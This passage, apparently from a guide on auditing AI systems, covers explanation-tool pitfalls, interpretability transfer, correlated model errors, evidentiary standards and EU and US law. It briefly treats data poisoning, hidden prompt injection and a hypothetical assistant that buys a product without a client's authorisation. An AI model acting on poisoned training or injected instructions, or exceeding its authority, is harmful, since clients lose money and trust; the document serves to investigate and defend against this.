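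The most direct check would use confirmed natural faults. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, mention a hip-fracture detection model that relied on the type of scanner. Researchers could collect such cases, add comparable models without the fault and give them all to investigators who do not know each model's history. However, the collection would contain only faults that people had found, so a tool would probably do better on it than on undiscovered faults.

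## Where methods fail to carry over between systems

Investigators who have tested a tool on one system will want to use it on others, and regulators who find a fault in one company's model will suspect its competitors' models too. Both can overestimate how well tools and findings carry over if they assume that a tool which ignores architecture works on any system, that different models contain the same internal parts, or that systems built from the same data or base model make the same mistakes.

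### What architecture-independent tools assume

LIME and KernelSHAP run on almost any system that returns outputs, but their results may be meaningless. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that such methods can lead to wrong conclusions. Several of the pitfalls they list, such as using a method in the wrong context or ignoring uncertainty, do not depend on how a model is built.

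These tools work best on classifiers that read one row of a table and return a score. Other systems break at least one of the assumptions below.

| Assumption | Classifier | Recommender | Controller | Language model or agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The set of inputs is fixed | Mostly true, but someone chose how to record them | False: the history keeps growing | True of one reading, false of a whole run | False: there are many ways to divide a text, and an agent fetches more |
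| Removing an input makes sense | True if another person's value can replace it | Partly: a history can lack one video, but outsiders can rarely delete it | Rarely: a speed reading of zero means the car has stopped | Partly: deleting a word can change the meaning of the rest |
| Queries leave no trace | Usually true | False: watching a video changes the feed | False within a run, true if the simulator restarts | True of a model in a new conversation, false of an agent with a memory |
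| The system is stable | Usually true between updates | False: the available content changes | True in a simulator with fixed random seeds | Usually false |
| The output is a single score | Sometimes it is only yes or no | False: it is a ranked list | False, but a robustness value can serve as one | False: someone has to turn the text into a number |

Even a loan file has no single correct list of inputs. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained a model on US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They then grouped age into 12 bands in the explanation, without changing the model or SHAP. For one person, age fell from the most important input to the fifth most important. In other tests, merging White people with Black or Asian people into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly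 zero. A company could use this to hide discrimination. However, Patel found that age bands rarely changed the order of the inputs. Investigators should still choose the representation themselves and try more than one.

To measure an input's contribution, a tool has to replace it with another value. Patel points out that if a file stores occupation as a separate yes-or-no column for each job, LIME changes each column independently and creates people with two occupations or none. Averages cause a similar problem when jobs have code numbers, because the average of codes 3 and 8 is 5.5, which doesn't correspond to any job. These files are impossible by definition, whereas correlated inputs can produce files that are only unlikely. Patel avoided this by treating occupation as one input and replacing it only with real occupations.

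Methods that explain a decision by varying the current input can mislead when the system remembers earlier inputs. *TimeSHAP* (2020) explains that KernelSHAP changes only the current input and ignores what a model has retained from earlier ones. Suppose a bank's system reads a customer's payments one at a time and blocks the card when the day's total passes €1,000. The customer has already spent €990 and then spends another €20. A tool that varies only the last payment will attribute the block entirely to the €20. The investigator has to vary the earlier payments too, and reset the system before replaying each sequence.

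If a system can respond differently to the same input, irrelevant inputs can look important. For example, a language model's replies with and without a word in the prompt may differ by chance. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes a method that stores the model's answer to each combination of inputs and reuses it. This restores the mathematical properties of Shapley values, but only for the stored answers. If the stored answers with and without an irrelevant word happen to differ, the word still gets credit. Averaging many replies to each combination addresses the problem more directly, but takes more queries.

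A decision alone may give a local method too little information. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who scores below 600, and an applicant scores 480. If none of the variants of her application that LIME generates scores above 540, the lender refuses them all, and LIME's slopes are all zero even if income strongly affects the score. If the method uses the score instead, it can highlight an input that affects the score but not the decision. When Patel grouped ages into bands, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bands, SHAP's score for age changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same.

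*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that, for systems with several outputs, no method can keep all the Shapley properties and also give joint credit across outputs. Each output therefore needs its own calculation, so a list of ten recommended videos needs ten explanations. An investigator interested in the list as a whole should first reduce it to one number, such as the share of videos that favour a particular party.

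### Whether internal tools work on other architectures

Most tools for reading a language model's internals come from research on transformers, the design behind most current language models. When a transformer processes a token, components called attention heads let it draw directly on earlier tokens. A state-space model, such as Mamba, instead compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory.

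In 2024, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three kinds of transformer tool on Mamba and on RWKV, another model with a compressed memory. All three largely worked without redesign:

- Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations to encourage a behaviour. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a comparable transformer.
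- The tuned lens translates the activations at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next word. As in transformers, the predictions improved from layer to layer.
- Probes are simple classifiers trained on activations. The researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever a prompt mentioned "Bob", then used probes to look for the right answer inside the model. One common type of probe had an AUC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. A related method for detecting unusual behaviour did slightly worse on Mamba, at 0.79 compared with 0.84.

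The tuned lens's success is unsurprising, because it requires only that each layer add an update to a running total, which all these models do. Paulo and colleagues did not test tools that identify which components perform a particular computation. These tools depend more on the architecture, and later studies had more trouble with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says researchers have adapted several techniques to state-space and vision-language models "with varying success".

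### What researchers had to rebuild

Mamba has no explicit attention heads, so Mohan, Gupta and colleagues had to define a new unit of analysis in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026). They calculated how strongly each token influenced later ones and used the results to compute a weighted sum of the model's internal states. They then amplified the parts of this sum that seemed to limit performance. Across seven models and six benchmarks, this improved performance by an average of 8.27%. But in the main model they selected 668 of 768 parts, so the method did little to narrow down the source of the problem.

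Researchers removed parts associated with factual knowledge from Mamba and from a transformer. Mamba became worse at predicting all nine types of fact, such as capitals and record labels, while the transformer became worse at two and better at seven. Parts that researchers identify as equivalent in two architectures may therefore have different functions.

Diffusion language models required other changes because they start with masked text and fill it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted sparse autoencoders to two of these models and described the transfer as "not plug-and-play". They had to choose whether to train the autoencoders on masked or visible positions, and they had to apply steering at every step. The adapted autoencoders found features that people could interpret, and steering often worked better than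 in ordinary language models.

Researchers often check an autoencoder's quality by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. This check also gave a different result in the early layers of the diffusion models, where the replacement sometimes improved the predictions. An investigator therefore can't assume that a score which indicates a good autoencoder on one architecture means the same on another.

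For recommenders, the main change was in how to interpret the results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) used two small transformers that predict the next item in a user's history. It compared the autoencoder's features with film genres, whereas researchers working with text often have a language model describe what each feature responds to. The correlation between each genre and its best feature averaged 0.44, ranging from 0.29 for crime to 0.71 for horror. Replacing a layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction barely affected the recommendations. The next film appeared in the top ten 17.2% of the time, compared with 17.4% before. However, this method can identify only features that match an existing label, so it would miss a feature that responded to something nobody had labelled, such as political slant.

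### What failed to transfer

A tool can fail even on the next version of the same model. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, used a probe to find units in Mamba that respond strongly to the start of a text. In Mamba-1, switching these units off made the model's predictions much worse than switching off the same number of other units at random, so the probe had found units that mattered.

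Mamba-2 groups its units into heads that share a control. In its largest version, the probe picked out 254 heads, and switching them off did serious damage, as it had in Mamba-1. But switching off another set of heads, which had only 13 in common with the first, had at least as large an effect. The probe had missed other important heads, and an investigator who relied on its success with Mamba-1 might have reported the 254 as the sole cause.

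High similarity figures can also be misleading. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of the features they found in a small Mamba model were strongly aligned with a feature in a small transformer. For each Mamba feature, they searched 32,768 transformer features for the one with the greatest overlap, calculated as

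J = tokens on which both features are active / tokens on which at least one is active

An overlap of 1 would mean the two features were always active together. The highest overlap the researchers found was 0.41. They counted anything above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they chose after seeing the results. They acknowledge that they had no baseline for comparison. Two unrelated features, each active on half of all tokens, would have an overlap of 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. Without knowing what overlap chance would produce, an investigator can't use the 99.98% figure to justify moving a tool from one model to the other.

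### Translating a tool from one model to another

Researchers can measure how two models' activations correspond instead of assuming that the models have matching parts. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues did this with 11 language models from five families in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026). For each pair, they ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map that converts one model's activations into the other's. They then used the map to move tools between the models.

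One tool scored possible answers to multiple-choice questions by how likely they were to be correct. The measure of its success was "recovery", the improvement from the transferred tool divided by the improvement from the second model's own tool. If the second model's own tool raised accuracy from 50% to 80% and the transferred one raised it to 74%, recovery would be 24/30, or 80%. A second tool judged whether film reviews were positive.

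| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery on science questions | Recovery on questions about common misconceptions | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar tasks from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and examples of the task itself | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

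The models' own review tools had an average accuracy of 89.5%, so transferred tools matched them when the prompts were suitable. With unsuitable prompts, a transferred tool could be worse than none, as the negative figure shows. The ordinary questions included 600 from the science dataset, yet recovery on that dataset was only 16%. The tool reads a question followed by a possible answer, but the map was fitted only on questions.

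The models' family and size made little difference compared with the choice of prompts. But all 11 models are transformers, so the study does not show that the approach would work between a transformer and Mamba. The investigator also needs access to both models' internals, though the examples from the second model don't need to be labeled with correct answers. Armstrong and colleagues provide a "coverage score" that estimates how much of a tool the map's prompts cover. The score correlated with recovery across more than 16,000 runs, so an investigator could use it to reject a poor map before trying the tool.

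### Whether related systems make the same mistakes

Two lenders may train their models on the same credit records or adapt the same base model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether sharing of this kind makes systems fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share one would expect if the failures were independent:

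H = P(all systems fail) / [P(system 1 fails) × P(system 2 fails) × …]

If two lenders each misjudge 10% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, about 1% of applicants should be misjudged by both. If 3% are in fact misjudged by both, then H, the ratio of the observed overlap to the expected overlap, is 3.

The researchers first trained models for related tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance, on either the same people's records or different people's records from the same source. Sharing records generally increased H, but sometimes made no difference or reduced it. The models' error rates were nearly identical either way, so an audit of each model's accuracy would not have revealed the overlap.

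Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. In one experiment, models had to recognise whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or necklaces. Models trained from scratch had the most similar failures, although Bommasani and colleagues had expected this of models adapted from the same base. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while the base model's broader training protected the adapted models from this.

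In tests on text, the amount of sharing was also a poor predictor of how similar models' failures were. Models adapted by a method that left 99.92% of the base model's parameters unchanged had failures about as similar as those of models adapted by a method that changed every parameter. Only models that kept the whole base and added a simple classifier on top had clearly more similar failures.

### How often language models agree when they are wrong

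*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, the study checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Average agreement when both were wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
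| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Increase if the models came from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if they had the same base architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |

The increases in the last two rows are adjusted for differences in accuracy. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, this agreement was about 5.5 points higher, more than twice the increase for models from the same company.

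The comparison with random answers probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong answers attracts 70% of mistakes and the others 15% each, two independent models will agree

0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535

or 53.5% of the time. Much of the 60% on Helm could therefore come from the questions. This doesn't explain why models from the same company agree more, but those effects are much smaller.

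Public information about shared components can also miss close similarities that comparing outputs would reveal. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

The agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a rate of 60% does not mean that the second model will repeat 60% of the first one's mistakes. If the second model is wrong on 40% of the questions the first one missed, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it repeats only 24% of the first model's mistakes.

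Correlated errors also affect investigations that use a language model as a judge. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. An investigator should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts against known answers for each model under test.

In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But competent recruiters would also reject some of the same people, since every firm was filling the same kind of job. The 20% therefore includes justified rejections as well as shared mistakes.

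Later work suggests that fine-tuning preserves some of a base model's internal structure. Wang and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on a base diffusion model worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer. That result supports reusing the autoencoders on most layers, but it does not show that the two versions make the same mistakes. The comparison of SHAP explanations across 20 datasets showed that even models that make the same decision can rely on different inputs.

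### Before reusing a tool or a finding

Most of these problems show up in small tests, which an investigator can run before relying on a tool or a finding in a new case:

1. Write down what counts as an input, what removing one means and which single number the tool will explain. If any of these has no sensible answer for the new system, choose another tool.
2. Send the same query several times, then again after some unrelated queries. Differences among the first answers point to randomness, and a consistent change afterwards suggests memory or an update.
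3. Divide or encode the inputs in another reasonable way and see whether the main result changes.
4. If the tool reads internals, switch off the parts it identifies and compare the effect with that of several other sets of the same size, including the most active parts that the tool did not select.
5. Repeat the test with planted faults on the new kind of system, because error rates measured on the old one may not apply.
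6. To reuse a finding, submit cases that the first system got wrong, along with similar cases it got right. If the second system is wrong on 45 of 100 in the first group and 15 of 100 in the other, the first system's mistakes help predict the second's. If it is wrong on 15 in both groups, they do not, and the second system needs its own investigation.

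## Deciding what outside evidence can prove

After testing, an investigator has to decide which claims the results justify. Claims about an AI system usually fall at one of four levels, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The system behaved this way | Authentic records of its outputs, or enough test queries to give a rate with a margin of error | Altered transcripts, an update, or a provider that recognised the tests |
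| This input caused the behaviour | Repeated runs that change only this input, with a control for chance and rewording | An edit that also changed something else |
| This internal fault caused it | A change to the suspected part or training data that removes the behaviour, when similar changes elsewhere do not | Another part with the same effect |
| Someone intended it | Messages, approvals, test reports and other records of what people knew and decided | A mistake, or an outsider using somebody's account |

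An investigator can sometimes establish a later claim without establishing an earlier one. An email might prove that a manager told engineers to penalise certain applicants, even if the model never learned to penalise them.

The conclusion an investigator can draw also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a hypothesis test, in which one position stands until the evidence overturns it, like a legal presumption. Suppose a contract allows harmful replies at most 1% of the time, and an investigator finds three in 149. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.7% to 5.8%. Because that interval includes rates above and below the limit, the evidence is too weak to prove a breach, if the burden is on the customer, or compliance, if it is on the provider.

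### Three verdicts on one incident

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident involving a financial assistant. Five causes are plausible at the start: poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document, malicious instructions hidden in text the assistant read, a model update, and weak controls on transactions. Investigators should also consider that the model may have caused harm while working as designed, without any attack.

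The firm can test only the causes outside the model, so its finding gets medium confidence. Even its evidence that the transaction checks ran as configured does not rule them out as a cause, since the configuration may have been too lax.

The provider's high-confidence link to poisoned fine-tuning examples comes from training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such techniques can indicate a cause but not prove it, because in large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the suspect examples and see whether the steering stops.

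The regulator's conclusion warrants low confidence because the provider has since updated the model. The regulator can show a systematic pattern by using a surrogate model, but cannot determine whether the provider's model or its input caused the pattern.

Giving each investigator a single grade obscures the difference between knowing what a system did and knowing why. With authentic transcripts, the regulator could be almost certain that the assistant recommended the product and still have no idea why it did. Cen and Alur are more optimistic about outside evidence, and say that query results can be definitively attributed to the system. But they assume that the auditor can query that system, and this regulator arrived too late to do so.

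None of the three parties establishes intent. The poisoned examples could have come from an attacker, a dishonest employee or a dataset that somebody bought in good faith. The workflow has not been tested on real investigations, so there is no evidence yet of how often its grades would be right.

### The argument for internal access

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can prove that a system has a fault but not that it has none, since an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Their example is a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only look for examples of pandering. With internal access, the auditor could train a classifier on the model's activations to guess whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the auditor would have better evidence that the chatbot treats both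 groups alike, but would still have to rule out that the classifiers were poor.

Internal access also lets an auditor study a model separately from the filters around it, and fine-tune it to look for abilities that safety training has hidden. The auditor can search for harmful inputs more efficiently too, by calculating how changes to the input would affect the output. Outsiders can get some of this advantage by developing attacks on open models and then trying them on closed ones, which is how researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

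Even complete access to a model's weights would not establish what its developers intended, so Casper and colleagues want auditors to have documents as well. Auditors can use training records to trace a risk to a deliberate choice, and internal test reports to find out what a developer did after learning of a problem.

Cen and Alur agree that queries are sometimes insufficient and cannot reveal developers' intentions. They differ from advocates of wider access mainly on what auditors should receive by default. They want auditors to have at least query access, and more only when a particular claim requires it, because wider access can expose trade secrets and personal data and takes more of an auditor's limited time and expertise. They consider full access often unnecessary, since an audit that has to work on many systems cannot be tailored to each one.

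Casper and colleagues propose protecting secrets by keeping the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors could run their analyses through a remote interface or work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. They acknowledge that the problem of building an interface that is both flexible and secure remains unsolved. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's offices found that working on site does not guarantee the right access either.

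### What internal tests added in 2026

Internal tools had mixed results when Sheshadri and colleagues used them to look for hidden behaviours, but measuring a suspected bias is a different task. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, test whether a model's decisions depend on gender or race:

1. Give the model texts that express gender to different degrees, and find the direction in its activations that tracks it.
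2. Remove explicit mentions of gender from the loan files.
3. While the model processes each file, remove the gender signal from its activations and add a chosen amount, λ, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine).
4. Plot the model's decisions against λ. The slope measures how much they depend on gender.

The researchers compared this with ordinary queries that stated the applicant's gender. They then ran a third test, also using only queries, in which a first name suggested the gender. The table gives the difference in predicted bad credit between women and men, in percentage points. A negative number means the model rated men as worse credit risks.

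| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Most strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Ministral | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3 adapted for finance | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

The steering figures are slopes, so their sizes are only roughly comparable with the other figures. For Llama 3.1, stating the gender revealed almost no bias, but steering and names both revealed it. An outsider could therefore have found this gap with better-chosen queries, but steering gave the researchers a reason to look for it. The gap depended heavily on the choice of names and fell to 1.3 points when the test included slightly less gendered names.

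The results for race were less consistent. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, had to decide from a single statement whether to convict a defendant. It convicted speakers of African American Language 2.9 points more often than speakers of White Mainstream English. Steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers produced a difference of 19.7 points. But the difference was only 4.6 points when the researchers derived the steering direction from other texts, and when they stated the speaker's race outright, the model convicted Black speakers 14.7 points less often. An auditor who reported only the 19.7-point difference would greatly overstate what the tests established.

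Steering assumes that a single direction can represent race or gender, which may be false. It can also put a model into a state that no real loan application would produce. It can show that a model's decisions are sensitive to gender, but not that gender decided a particular applicant's case.

Internal evidence can also mislead whoever writes the report. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write 600 reports about 60 passages of AI policy, using different kinds of evidence. Some of the evidence came from the passage, and some described a second model's internal activity as it processed the passage. Reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5.

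| | Evidence from the passage | Internal evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.68 | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| Claims tied to the passage | 4.52 | 3.25 | 4.50 |
| Usefulness | 4.68 | 4.00 | 4.92 |
| Misuse of evidence (lower is better) | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.13 |

Reports with internal evidence cited an average of 10.1 items, compared with 3.9 for reports without it, but their claims were less closely tied to the passage. Yoo also supplied internal evidence from the wrong passage. The model could still read the right passage, and 39 of the 60 reports were mostly correct but seriously misused the evidence. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

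Because the answers were in the passages, the experiment provides little evidence on whether internal access helps to find a fault in a model. A more capable model might also have noticed the mismatch. But swapping in evidence from another case is still a useful way to check any report that cites internal evidence. If the conclusion stays the same after the swap, it did not depend on the original evidence.

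### Reading X's published code

Source code might seem to settle what a system does. X has published much of the code behind its recommender, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the version it released in September 2025. At about 615,000 lines it was too long to read through, so they worked backwards from the feed that users see:

1. List the features that X describes as active or new.
2. Start with the code that assembles the For You feed and follow its connections to each feature.
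3. Set aside any code that the current feed does not reach.
4. Trace each remaining signal to its source, or to the point where it leaves the published code.
5. Classify each component by how much an outsider can inspect, and record everything that is missing.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts more than 48 hours old are dropped before scoring |
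| II: Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | A penalty for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III: Interface only | That the code calls another system, and what comes back | Labels from X's language model, Grok, for spam or violence |
| IV: Opaque | Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts |

They found 13 missing dependencies, meaning models, services, lists and settings that the running code needs but X did not publish. Some of these determine how posts are ranked. An external model called Navi predicts how likely the viewer is to like a post, reply to it and so on. The code then calculates

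score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) × adjustments

where each p is one of the predicted probabilities and each w is the weight X gives to that kind of engagement. The published code contains neither the model nor the real weights. All 30 weights default to 0.0, which would give every post a score of zero, and X can set different values when the system runs.

Someone who knew the probabilities still could not work out the order without the weights. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.08. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 analysis that found a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With that ratio, B ranks higher, with 0.86 to A's 0.37.

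The effect of paying for a blue checkmark is similarly unclear. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of checkmarked subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run in the 2025 version, but whether a post's author has a checkmark is still one of the inputs to the ranking model. The checkmark could raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference.

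The release also contained old code that could have misled an investigator. It still included three feed pipelines from 2023, which refer to 36 settings that the release does not define. These settings include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader who didn't check whether the current feed uses this code might have reported that X was secretly suppressing its competitors.

Even the parts that outsiders can inspect are evidence only about the published code, because nobody outside X can confirm that X runs it. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the rewritten recommender that X published in a separate repository in January 2026. Outside audits of X's feed can establish that a skew exists. Investigators can use the code to identify a mechanism to investigate, but they need the live settings or an experiment to prove that it caused the skew.

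### Researchers' access under EU law

Researchers may be able to request some of the missing material under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to non-public data they need to study systemic risks, such as effects on elections. For the blue checkmark, Bekavac and Mayer suggest requesting the ranking scores of matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. This would be equivalent to testing a matched pair of loan files, but inside the platform.

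Whether a platform would have to provide this is uncertain, because the article neither mentions nor excludes source code. According to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), the law does not define "data", and platforms interpret the word narrowly to mean aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Such datasets would not reveal how a checkmark affects a particular post. Regulators have a clearer power, since they can require a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

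Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers only platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of covered services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) says the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI services. Article 40 gives researchers no right to data from a credit agency or a financial firm's own assistant.

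### Machine-generated evidence in court

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert witness who relies on an AI tool to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. An investigator testifying about an AI system would normally have to meet the same standard. Tests with planted faults can supply the error rates a court may ask for.

The rules are less clear when nobody testifies as an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) quotes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents this testimony. An automated auditor's report could raise the same problem if a party submitted it without an expert.

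A proposed Rule 707 would apply the expert standard to such evidence. In May 2026, the judiciary's advisory committee revised the proposal instead of advancing it, as Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains. Under the revised draft, a party offering AI output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests. The draft's explanatory note asks judges to consider whether:

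- the training data represent the people in the case
- anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- the system keeps records that allow others to reproduce or audit its output
- the opposing party and independent evaluators can get access to it

If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the note advises courts to reject the evidence in most cases. The party offering it could still get it admitted by having an expert describe the system's training and by showing that its error rate is low.

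Proving where an output came from is a separate matter. Under existing Rule 902(13), a certificate can establish that a printout is an authentic record from a particular system, but the other side can still argue that its contents are wrong. The committee has also drafted a rule for suspected deepfakes, which could matter when the evidence is a recording or a screenshot of a chatbot conversation. A party alleging a fake would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely authentic than not.

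Neither draft is in force, so for now judges have to apply the existing rules. In June 2026, the committee that oversees the rules sent Rule 707 back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

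### A finding at the right strength

A good finding includes a separate grade for each claim and the evidence for it. The example below is a joint report that the firm and the provider might write about the financial assistant if they cooperated. Its figures are invented, and the retraining test goes beyond what Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe.

> We consider it established that the assistant promoted the product. Between 2 and 27 March, it did so in 212 of the 530 logged conversations about savings, and on 27 March it bought the product for a client who had not authorised the purchase. The logs match the hashes we lodged that day. We found no clear evidence that the suspect document caused the promotion. When we replayed one client's request on the preserved version of the system, the assistant recommended the product in 38 of 100 replays with the document and 36 of 100 with an ordinary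 document in its place. The document could still have raised the rate by up to about 15 percentage points. The evidence strongly supports poisoned training data as a cause. The provider retrained three copies of the model without 60 suspect examples, and three more without 60 examples chosen at random from the rest. In 100 replays on each copy, the first three recommended the product no more than 3 times each, and the other three at least 33 times each. Nobody outside the provider has repeated this test. We have not established that anyone intended the harm. A contractor's account uploaded the 60 suspect examples on 14 January, but we do not know who was using the account or whether that person knew what the examples would do.
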